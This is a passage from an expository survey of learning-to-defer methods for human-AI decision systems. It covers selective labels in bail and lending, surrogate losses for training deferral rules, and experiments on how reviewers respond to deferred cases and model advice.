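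The method is also limited because it scores every decision by what the defendant would do if released without conditions. If a defendant pays cash bail, goes free and commits a crime, the decision to require bail may count as correct even though it did not prevent the crime.

### Why a model acting alone can only be bounded

The trial has no arm in which the model decides. The model's recommendation is known for every case, but the outcome is missing when the model would release someone the judge detained.

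Suppose the model would release 750 people in each arm, and let P be the number of them who would be rearrested. The model would make P false negatives and T − (750 − P) false positives. Judges without advice make 130 false negatives and T − 580 false positives. Subtracting the judges' errors from the model's removes T and leaves

2P − 300

The comparison now depends on P alone. Among the 750 people, the judges' releases revealed these outcomes:

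| | Released and rearrested | Released, not rearrested | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 100 | 540 | 110 |
| With advice | 95 | 565 | 90 |

Since the two arms contain similar people, P must be at least 100, the larger of the two rearrest counts. At least 565 of the 750 would not be rearrested, so P is at most 185. The model would therefore make between 100 fewer and 70 more errors than the judges without advice. Using both arms leaves 85 outcomes in doubt, fewer than in either arm alone.

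These bounds are wide because judges detained many people whom the model would release. With a single group of judges, D’Amour shows, the width is

(1 + ℓ) × share of cases that the human refuses and the model accepts

The comparison between a judge and a model is uncertain only when the judge detained someone the model would release, because we never see what that person would have done. If the model would detain someone the judge released, the outcome is known. If both would detain someone, they are right or wrong together, so the missing outcome doesn't affect which is more accurate. A model can therefore be compared exactly with the judges if it is stricter in every case where they disagree. The hardest models to evaluate are those that would release many more people, or lend to many more.

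Ben-Michael and colleagues also use the bounds to set a cautious deferral rule. The model's recommendation replaces the human's decision only in the kinds of case where the model would have the lower loss even at the bound least favourable to it.

The same data can put bounds on any model that decides alone, as long as its recommendations can be computed afterwards. A new model that advises people is harder to evaluate, because they may respond to it differently, and hospitals cannot run a trial for every update. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for this case from two main assumptions. One is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for the patient than an incorrect one. The other is that doctors rely more on a model that performs well on similar patients, which helps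 patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong.

For example, suppose a new model correctly suggests that a patient has pneumonia, and 70% of its alarms for such patients are right. An older model in the trial made the same suggestion, and 80% of its alarms for such patients were right. The patient should then do no better with the new model than with the old one, so the outcome with the old model is an upper bound on the outcome with the new one.

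An old trial can disprove these assumptions but not confirm them. The first assumption is false if patients did better with a model that misdiagnosed them than with one that diagnosed them correctly. The method works best when the true diagnosis eventually becomes known for everyone in the trial, so it suits hospitals better than bail courts.

### When the recorded answer is an opinion

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses another way to fill in missing outcomes, which is to trust the experts where they agree. If nearly every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the analyst treats those defendants as high-risk. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but the analyst can't detect errors they share.

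In many datasets, every "true" answer is only a professional's judgement. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show cancer, but the panel of radiologists whose majority vote sets the labels recognises only 15 of them. A model that finds all 20 is counted as having five false positives, while a radiologist who misses the same five as the panel gets a perfect score. A deferral rule based on these scores would send too many scans to the radiologist, and only biopsies or later diagnoses would show the mistake.

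Research on deferral often relies on such labels. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes four standard test sets, two of which treat the majority vote as the correct answer. Three people labelled each tweet in the hate speech set, and 30 classified each image in the galaxy set. Results on these two sets measure how well a person or model agrees with the majority.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that a difference between patient groups in medical records could reflect a real difference in health or a bias in diagnosis, and that it is impossible to tell which from the records alone. Collecting more data of the same kind will therefore not reveal the bias. The paper suggests comparing the labels with other health outcomes, re-examining a sample of records closely, or running a dedicated experiment.

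### Measuring the effect of deferral itself

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure what human reviews achieve once a deferral system is running. It treats deferral like a medical treatment and estimates how much deferral changes the accuracy of decisions in the deferred cases.

The effect of deferral is easy to measure if the model also records an answer for each deferred case. It is the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. In the loan example, analysts were right on 88% of the 250 files in band B and the software on 80%, an effect of eight points. The more common measure, the accuracy of the whole system minus that of the model alone, gives only two points because a quarter of the files went to an analyst. A manager deciding whether reviews are worth their cost needs the eight-point figure, which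 can also be found by dividing the two points by the share of cases deferred.

On the hate speech data, the effect was 1.9 points when people decided every case and 29.5 points when they decided only the 10% of cases that the system ranked highest for deferral. On the galaxy images, people were less accurate than the model on the deferred cases whenever coverage was below 70%, and there was no clear benefit at higher coverage.

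Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because its owner will not share them with an auditor. Palomba and colleagues then compare cases just below the deferral threshold, which the model decides, with cases just above it, which people decide. If the model is right on 78% of its cases and people are right on 84% of theirs, deferral adds about six percentage points of accuracy at that threshold, and the system should probably defer more. At the best threshold, the difference should be close to zero. In a test on artificial data, the difference was −36 points when the model decided 20% of cases and +49 points when it decided 60%. It was indistinguishable from zero when the model decided between 40% and 50%, where the system was most accurate.

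This comparison assumes that neither the human's accuracy nor the model's would jump at the threshold for some other reason. It would be misleading if, for example, crossing the threshold also triggered an extra credit check. It does not measure accuracy in cases far from the threshold, and it needs a lot of data. On the real datasets, most estimates were not statistically significant.

Both versions need the correct answer for the cases they compare, so they do not solve the selective labels problem. An auditor of a bail court would still not know what the detained defendants would have done if released.

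Later work addresses missing outcomes directly, for choices such as which of two treatments to give. The records show only how each patient fared on the treatment they received, and doctors may have chosen it for unrecorded reasons that also affected the result. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, use a number, Λ, to cap how far unrecorded facts could have changed the odds of treatment. A Λ of 1 means they had no influence. If Λ is 2, a patient whose record suggests a 50% chance of treatment may really have had any chance from 33% to 67%.

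Given Λ, the method calculates a range for the patient's average outcome under each treatment. In one of their examples, the ranges are 5 to 15 and 8 to 18, where higher is better. They overlap for 7 units out of a combined span of 13, so the target probability of deferral is 7/13, or 0.54. The second treatment has the higher midpoint and gets a target of 0.61, so a model that matched these targets would choose it without asking the doctor. A simpler rule defers whenever the difference between treatments could be zero. Here the difference could be anything from −7 to 13, so that rule would defer.

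In simulations, Li and colleagues' method outperformed earlier ones at nearly every assumed value of Λ. But the true value cannot be determined from the records, so someone has to judge how much the doctors knew that was not recorded. The method also assumes that doctors will decide deferred cases as they decided similar cases in the past.

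## Training a deferral rule from past cases

To apply the optimal rule, a designer must estimate from past cases how often the human and the model are right. Each training case must include the information the model will see, the true outcome and the human's decision. A lender would need the application, the repayment record and the analyst's decision, but not a record of what else the analyst knew. The methods below all treat the recorded outcomes as complete and correct, so they don't solve the selective labels problem.

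The human's decision must also come from a different source than the outcome. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chest X-rays, where the agreed reading of three or more radiologists can serve as the outcome and a different radiologist's reading as the human's decision. If one radiologist supplied both, that person would never appear wrong, and the trained rule would defer every scan to the human.

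### Estimating the two error rates separately

The simplest method is to train the model as usual, estimate its chance of error and the human's on each case, and compare the two. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this with photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. One neural network graded the photographs. Two smaller networks estimated how likely that network was to misjudge each photograph, and how likely a doctor was. To train the estimate for doctors, the researchers treated disagreement among doctors as a sign of error. Each photograph then got the score

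estimated human error − estimated model error

and the model decided the photographs with the highest scores.

The researchers compared every answer with a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were more likely than the model to be right on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the improvement came from having doctors read some photographs more than once. If doctors have time to read every photograph once and the model takes half of them, doctors can read each of the others twice.

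Ranking the photographs by their true error rates, which would not be available in practice, gave much better results than ranking them by estimated rates. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better estimates of who will err might help more than small improvements to the diagnostic model.

Separate training suits an institution that has records of many outcomes but few human decisions. A hospital can train its model on every scan with a known diagnosis, and estimate doctors' errors from the smaller set of scans that doctors have read for that purpose. The drawback is that the model is trained as if it had to decide every case.

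Suppose a lender uses a simple formula that cannot fit both salaried and self-employed applicants well:

| | Errors on 600 self-employed | Errors on 400 salaried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise formula | 90 (15%) | 60 (15%) | 150 |
| Formula fitted to salaried applicants | 240 (40%) | 20 (5%) | 260 |
| Analyst | 30 (5%) | 80 (20%) | 110 |

A lender that trains the formula without accounting for the analyst will choose the compromise, which makes 150 errors, over the formula fitted to salaried applicants, which makes 260. If the lender then defers self-employed applicants to the analyst, the analyst makes 30 errors and the compromise formula makes 60, for a total of 90. With the formula fitted to salaried applicants, the total would have been 30 + 20 = 50.

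### Training the model and the rule together

To find the better formula, the lender has to train the model and the deferral rule together. The goal is to minimise the number of errors the whole system makes on the training cases, but standard training methods cannot do this directly. These methods change the model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small change usually leaves every decision the same, so the error count does not change and cannot be used to choose a direction. Designers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count.

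The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed treats deferral as one more possible answer. For a loan, the options are "default", "repay" and "defer". The model gives each option a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The system chooses the option with the largest share. If q_true is the share of the correct answer and q_defer the share of deferral, the loss on one training case is

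−log q_true − c × log q_defer

where c is 1 if the human was right about that case and 0 if not.

The term −log q_true is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the share of the correct answer grows. The term −c × log q_defer shrinks as the share of deferral grows, but it is added only when the human was right. Suppose a borrower defaulted and the shares were 0.5 for default, 0.2 for repay and 0.3 for defer. If the analyst wrongly expected repayment, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the analyst expected the default, the loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.3 = 1.90, and training will raise the share of deferral for similar applications.

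Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent, which means that a system that minimises it perfectly makes the same decisions as the optimal rule. At the minimum, the share of each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + h(x), where h(x) is the human's chance of being right, and the share of deferral is h(x) divided by 1 + h(x). All the shares have the same denominator, so the option most likely to be right always has the largest share. In band B of the earlier loan example, the software is right 80% of the time and the analysts 88%. The software's preferred answer therefore gets 0.80/1.88 = 0.43 and deferral gets 0.88/1.88 = 0.47, so the system defers.

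The loss Madras and colleagues used is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse.

Consistency assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern, so it does not guarantee that a simple model will specialise as the lender's formula should. In 200 simulations with linear models, the consistent surrogate was about as accurate as separate training. It became 6.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, only when the researchers dropped the −log q_true term for cases the human got right. The model was then no longer trained to fit those cases, but the surrogate also lost its guarantee of consistency.

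Joint training had a clearer advantage when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a simulated human who recognised five of the ten categories perfectly, joint training with the consistent surrogate reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Separate training has to fit two networks to the same few images, while joint training fits only one.

### Recovering the human's accuracy

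A lender that pays for each review needs to know how accurate the analyst is likely to be, as well as which option has the largest share. At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, the share of deferral is h(x)/(1 + h(x)), so the human's accuracy should be

q_defer / (1 − q_defer)

For band B, this correctly gives 0.47/0.53, or about 88%. But softmax allows the share of deferral to be anything up to 1, and a share of 0.6 would give the analyst an impossible accuracy of 0.6/0.4, or 150%.

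In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five categories and guessed on the others. The system's estimate of the human's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. The system can still defer the right cases, but nobody can use these estimates to judge the risk of an error after deferral or to decide whether a review is worth its cost.

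Their repair replaces the shares with separate yes-or-no questions, a design known as one-versus-all. For a loan, these are "Will the borrower default?", "Will the borrower repay?" and "Will the analyst be right?" Each gets its own probability between 0 and 1. The loss on one case is

−log p_true − Σ log(1 − p_wrong) − c × log p_human − (1 − c) × log(1 − p_human)

where the sum covers all the wrong answers. The parts with p_human now measure directly how well the system predicts the human's success. When the human is right, a low p_human raises the loss, and when the human is wrong, a high one does.

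This loss is also consistent. In the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between the human's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the softmax version after the researchers capped its impossible values at 100%. The new version was about as accurate as the softmax version, or more accurate, at detecting hate speech, classifying galaxies and diagnosing skin lesions. The drawback is that the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some answers are rare.

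### Perfect rules that training can miss

Simple models are attractive for deferral because they need less data, and human decisions are expensive to collect. Mozannar and colleagues therefore studied linear models, which divide cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. One line separates the model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and another separates deferred cases from the rest. They generated data on which some pair of lines made no errors. Separate training, the softmax surrogate and the one-versus-all surrogate all failed to find a pair with close to zero errors.

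The softmax surrogate fails partly because of the −log q_true term, which penalises a model for not fitting cases that the system will defer anyway. But Mozannar and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for any method, because finding a good pair of lines is NP-hard. Even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a single perfect line if one exists.

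In the proof, the human always answers "no". The system can then answer "yes" only if it keeps the case and the model outputs "yes", so the "yes" cases must lie on the correct side of both lines. Finding two such lines was already known to be hard.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and an exact search is still possible on moderately sized datasets. The researchers wrote the problem as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training case has a variable r, which is 1 if the system defers it, and a variable t, which is 1 if the model's own answer is wrong. If e is 1 when the human is wrong, the program minimises the sum over all cases of

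max(0, t − r) + r × e

This gives the same total as the system loss that Madras and colleagues used, but it never multiplies two of the program's variables. A designer can also add conditions, such as a limit on the share of cases deferred. But 1,000 training cases require 2,000 yes-or-no variables, and the program takes too long to solve for large datasets.

For those, Mozannar and colleagues proposed another surrogate:

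−2 log(q_true + c × q_defer)

When the human is right, this loss is low if the correct answer and deferral together have a large share. For the borrower whose default the analyst expected, the two shares add up to 0.8, so the loss is 0.45. Moving the whole share to deferral would reduce the loss to zero. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is lowest in such a case when the two shares are equal, so it keeps pushing the model towards the correct answer even though the model could defer.

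If a perfect pair of lines exists, fully minimising the new surrogate will find one. Training can get stuck before reaching the minimum, but in practice it reached zero training error on such data. On 1,000 simulated cases where no pair was perfect and the lowest achievable error rate was 7.5%, the integer program had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method. On real datasets, the new surrogate was about as accurate as the best of the earlier methods.

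### Adding a deferral rule to a finished model

Retraining a large model can cost too much, and a hospital that buys one may not be able to retrain it at all. A designer can instead leave the model unchanged and train just the deferral rule, as in CoDoC, a system for medical scans. The model then cannot specialise, so the rule has to rely on what the model already does well.

Deferring whenever the model's confidence is low requires no training, but it ignores the human. Another method gives each past case a score of 1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the human was right and 0 otherwise, then trains a rule to predict the score. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with a new one based on whether a case looks more like those the model handles well or those the human handles well.

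Their method uses two copies of every past case, one labelled "model" and the other "human". Each copy gets the weight

exp(−loss / γ)

where the loss is that of the model or the human on that case, and γ controls how sharply errors reduce the weight. If an error costs 1 and γ is 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0.14. A classifier then learns which label is more likely for each kind of case, taking the weights into account.

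In band B, the average weight is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.83 for the software and 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.90 for the analysts, so the rule defers to the analysts. In band C, the average is 0.74 for the software and 0.70 for the analysts, so the software decides. The lender can defer more or fewer cases by moving the classifier's threshold, without retraining it.

The researchers tested the methods on images, using a second neural network in place of the human. All the methods did about equally well on clean data. When the researchers added wrong labels, made some categories rare or trained the second network as a specialist, the new method was usually the best or second best. Deferral by confidence did very badly on skin images when the second network was a specialist. The method that predicts the score beat the new one in two of the altered settings but failed in another, so none of the methods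 is a safe choice in every setting.

### Making do with few human decisions

Institutions often know the outcomes of far more cases than they have human decisions for. Mozannar and Sontag tested one solution with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that had correct labels but no human answers, and 5,000 others that crowd workers had also classified. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether a person would be wrong, used its predictions in place of the missing human answers for the 50,000, and then trained the whole system. The surrogate loss depends only on whether the human was right, so they did not need to predict which wrong answer a person would give.

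This system was right on 96.3% of test images and sent 48% of them to a person. The separately trained system was right on 95.1%, about the same as people alone, but sent only 21% to a person. The first system therefore made one fewer error for about every 23 extra reviews, so at these settings it is the better choice only if preventing an error is worth more than that many reviews.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a deferral rule while collecting fewer human decisions. An "expert" here is any person or model that can receive a deferred case. Standard training collects a decision from every expert on every training case, but this method collects at most one per case. It keeps a set of candidate deferral rules that still fit the data and picks an expert at random for each case. It is more likely to collect that expert's decision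 when the candidate rules disagree about whether to defer the case to that expert. To correct for the uneven sampling, each decision is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected. If an expert is picked with probability 1/4 and their decision is then collected with probability 1/2, the overall chance is 1/8, so the decision counts eight times.

On ten public datasets, this method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. Some of the saving is automatic, because asking one expert instead of all 26 removes 96% of the queries. The experts were also artificial, and each was always right on one category and guessed on all the others. Court records are similar in that they contain one judge's decision per case, but researchers could correct them in the same way only if they knew how likely each judge was to be assigned each case.

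### Choosing among several experts

When several experts are available, the optimal rule gives each case to whoever is most likely to be right, whether that is the model or one of the experts. The simplest way to train such a rule is to extend Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate with one deferral option for each expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that such extensions can miss a perfect solution, just as the single-expert versions can.

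They also work less well as the number of experts grows. If the model is 90% likely to be right and each of ten similar experts is 80% likely, then at the minimum of the surrogate the model's answer gets a share of 0.9/9 = 0.100 and each expert gets 0.8/9 = 0.089. The order is correct, but the gap is so small that a slight training error can reverse it. The surrogate also gives a case that all ten experts got right eleven times the weight of one that none got right.

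Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, avoid this by separating the estimates. Softmax applies only to the possible answers, and each expert j gets an independent probability of being right, u_j. With J experts, the loss is

−log p_true − (λ/J) × Σ [c_j × log u_j + (1 − c_j) × log(1 − u_j)]

where c_j is 1 if expert j was right and λ sets the weight of the experts' part. Adding experts no longer changes how strongly each case affects the model's own answers.

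They compared this "decoupled" loss with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts with overlapping knowledge, and on CIFAR-10H, which contains crowd workers' answers for the same kind of images. The figures show the accuracy of the whole system:

| Training method | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 5 human answers | 20 human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
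| Mozannar and Sontag's loss, extended | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

With 32 simulated experts, the choice of loss function changes the results by more than 20 percentage points, and two of the three systems do worse than the model alone. But all three are within 0.6 points of each other when the expert answers come from humans. The simulated experts were designed to expose the weakness of the earlier loss functions, so the results with human answers are probably a better guide for an institution with human reviewers.

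When the decoupled loss uses separate networks for the model and the experts, it amounts to the simplest method in this section, a model plus an estimate of each expert's accuracy. On images of clothing, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between training the networks together and training them one after the other. Joint training may therefore add little for flexible models with enough data. It would matter more for the lender with the simple formula, because the decoupled loss with separate networks would still lead to the compromise that makes 90 errors instead of 50.

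A system can also choose what extra information to buy for the expert. One fraud analyst might do much better with data about the customer's device, while another gains nothing from it. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a rule to minimise errors plus fees. The rule chooses the expert and the information together, before seeing the information.

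Combining two ordinary surrogate losses, one for choosing the expert and one for deciding whether to get extra information, can select the wrong expert. Suppose expert A has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and expert B has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should choose A without extra information. But one natural surrogate, which multiplies the two losses, scores each expert by 2 × √(cost without × cost with), where lower is better. It chooses B, which scores 0.40, over A, which scores 0.60, because A's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would use.

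The method starts with one expert who decides without extra information, so this expert's errors are known for every training case. It then estimates how often each of the other choices errs when this reference expert is right and when the expert is wrong. If the reference expert errs on 20% of cases, and another choice errs on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong, that choice has an error rate of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Cases for which nobody bought the extra information still improve this calculation, because they help estimate the reference expert's error rate. In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, with models as the experts, the method had slightly lower total costs than a standard surrogate, for example 0.576 instead of 0.584.

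### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these comparisons use simulated experts, whose mistakes follow a pattern the researchers chose. A simulated expert who is perfect on five categories and guesses on five others gives a deferral rule an unusually clear pattern to learn. The human answers in CIFAR-10H come from crowd workers who labeled small pictures of everyday objects and animals. In the comparison above, each "expert" was a mixture of workers, because a different person could label each image.

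Mozannar and colleagues assembled a wider set of tests, including chest X-rays, hate speech and predictions of reoffending. For the X-rays and the hate speech, they picked the human's decision at random from the answers that made up the consensus, which favours deferral. The retina photographs that Raghu and colleagues used are more realistic because doctors graded them, but the doctors were grading images for a dataset, not treating patients. None of these tests pairs the decisions of working judges or loan analysts with what defendants and borrowers later did.

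## How people judge the cases and advice they are given

The training methods in the previous section learn a person's accuracy from past decisions and assume that it will stay the same once the rule is running. People usually made those decisions without a model, on the full, usual mix of cases. A deferral rule changes that mix, and it may also come with messages, such as a notice that the model has deferred or a display of what it would have predicted. Any of these can change how accurately people judge.

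### When most deferred cases have the same answer

Deferral rules tend to send people a large share of the rarer class, because a model is usually less confident on cases that were rare in its training data. Pesenti and colleagues showed this on chest X-rays, using training data in which about 3% of the scans showed a collapsed lung. They tried three methods: deferring when the model's confidence is low, comparing that confidence with an estimate of the human's, as Raghu and colleagues did, and training with the later surrogate loss of Mozannar and colleagues. When set to defer about 10% of all scans, the methods deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of those showing a collapsed lung.

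In a clinic where 32 of every 1,000 scans showed a collapsed lung, a rule might defer 100 scans, including 46% of those 32. About 15 of the deferred scans would then show a collapsed lung and 85 would not. One class can make up an even larger share of the deferred cases. When the researchers made one class of tweet rarer in the training data for detecting hate speech, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90% under all three methods.

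If a model is bad at a rare class, it may be right to send people more of those cases, but the changed mix can also affect how people judge them. To test this, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10% of the images for one group, 50% for another and 90% for the third. The images for all three groups came from the same set, the instructions were identical, and nobody was told whether their answers were right.

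| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% | 79% | 65% | 66% |

(The 78% and 65% for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the other averages.) People did worse on whichever class made up most of their images and better on the rare class, so the three groups hardly differ if both classes count equally. The statistical test found no significant overall effect of the mix. But most of the cases a deferral system passes to people come from the common class, which is why overall accuracy was about ten points lower in the lopsided groups. If the analysts in the earlier loan example lost ten points on band B, they would make 55 errors there instead of 30, and the lender would do better to leave those files to the software, which makes 50.

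Research on visual search would predict the opposite. Baggage screeners and radiologists tend to miss targets that rarely appear, so accuracy should have fallen on the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved like students in a multiple-choice exam who have answered "B" five times in a row and start to doubt the sixth. In the lopsided groups, the longer participants had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Long runs did not have this effect in the balanced group. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and do not regard it as conclusive.

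The result may not carry over to professionals. The participants were lay people who knew nothing about the mix of cases and had little reason to expect a lopsided one. A radiologist knows that most scans show no cancer, and might make the more familiar mistake of missing the rare one that does. The researchers also chose the 90–10 split themselves and removed images on which earlier volunteers had often disagreed. Still, the experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell reviewers roughly what mix of cases the rule sends them.

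### What to tell people about a deferred case

When a model defers a case, the system's designer can choose whether to show the reviewer the model's prediction and whether to tell them that the model deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested all four combinations on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their 198 participants judged whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred on every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that its predictions were right exactly half the time.

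Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they realised that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, on average across the conditions. This is a form of anchoring, in which people shift towards a suggested answer, and the effect was stronger when participants were unsure of their own answer.

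Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the rest. Even without seeing the prediction, people agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers.

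These two effects give a rough break-even point. If the model is right on a share q of deferred cases, showing its prediction helps when

5.1 × q > 8.7 × (1 − q)

or when q is above about 63%. In the full set of photographs from which the researchers drew their sample, the model was right on 58% of those it deferred, so hiding its predictions would still have been slightly better. The break-even point will differ elsewhere, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for experts.

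*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 196 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. One group received a random selection. Two other groups received photographs that a model had deferred, but only one of them knew this. Both of these groups were more accurate, more satisfied with the task and more confident of doing it well than the group with random photographs, and knowing about the deferral made no difference.

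The results probably differ from those of the wildlife experiment because the cases were selected differently. The wildlife rule deferred photographs whose model scores fell in an uncertain range, and people found those photographs hard too. Hemmer and colleagues' rule compared the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's, so it picked photographs that people were likely to get right. Part of their participants' higher accuracy therefore comes from easier cases and does not show that deferral improved anyone's judgment.

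In medicine, a notice of deferral can change which mistakes people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A model estimated the chance of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. On cases where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Accuracy partly recovered when clinicians instead saw a message that the model "defers to you".

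But clinicians who saw that message left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than clinicians with no model did. They may have thought the missing prediction meant that the model had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The increase was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating this condition may be worse than overtreating it, so such a system could make a hospital's decisions more accurate and still harm patients. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would still show some of them.

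### Following a model that is wrong

The clinicians who dropped from 62% to 50% showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether this bias fades as people see the model fail, using 223 physicians across two experiments. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

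The labels were false. The drug worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and did nothing for anyone in the other. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
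| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician gave it to about ten fewer of the 30 patients labeled "low" than of the 30 labeled "high". Each untreated patient's chance of recovery was 50 percentage points lower, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

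The labels also affected what the physicians could learn. A physician who seldom gives the drug to "low sensitivity" patients sees it help few of them, and so has little evidence that the label is wrong. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the physicians could have learned more by treating more of these patients. Those who treated more of them tended to rate the drug higher for this group.

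It was reasonable for the physicians to trust the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the disease or the patients and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. But after 60 patients their ratings should have moved closer to the truth. Vinas and colleagues did not include a group with no labels or a group with labels from a human colleague, so the experiments cannot show whether physicians trust an AI system's labels more than anyone else's.

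Experience seems to protect doctors from bad AI advice better when they know the disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a diagnostic task in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when an AI system gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the bad advice more often than experienced doctors did. Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people classifying tissue samples in a simulated task were less likely to adopt a biased system's mistakes when they had been told about possible errors.

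### Working out the best split from how people use advice

People can also give a good model too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for choosing a deferral rule that works whichever mistake people make, without requiring a theory of why they make it. The designer shows people the model's calibrated probability on every case and records how often they then decide correctly.

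Call the model's probability x, and the accuracy of people who see it V(x). A model acting alone would be right with probability x if it answered "yes" and 1 − x if it answered "no". The designer should therefore automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise leave it to a person. If people who see a probability of 90% are right on only 85% of those cases, the model should decide them.

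The curve V can also predict the effect of hiding the model's output. Suppose half the cases have a probability of 24% and half 81%. In the experiment described below, people who saw those numbers were right about 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. People who knew only the average probability, about 52%, would be right about 63% of the time, which is the curve's height at 52%. Showing the output is worthwhile where the curve dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points, and makes little difference where the curve is nearly straight.

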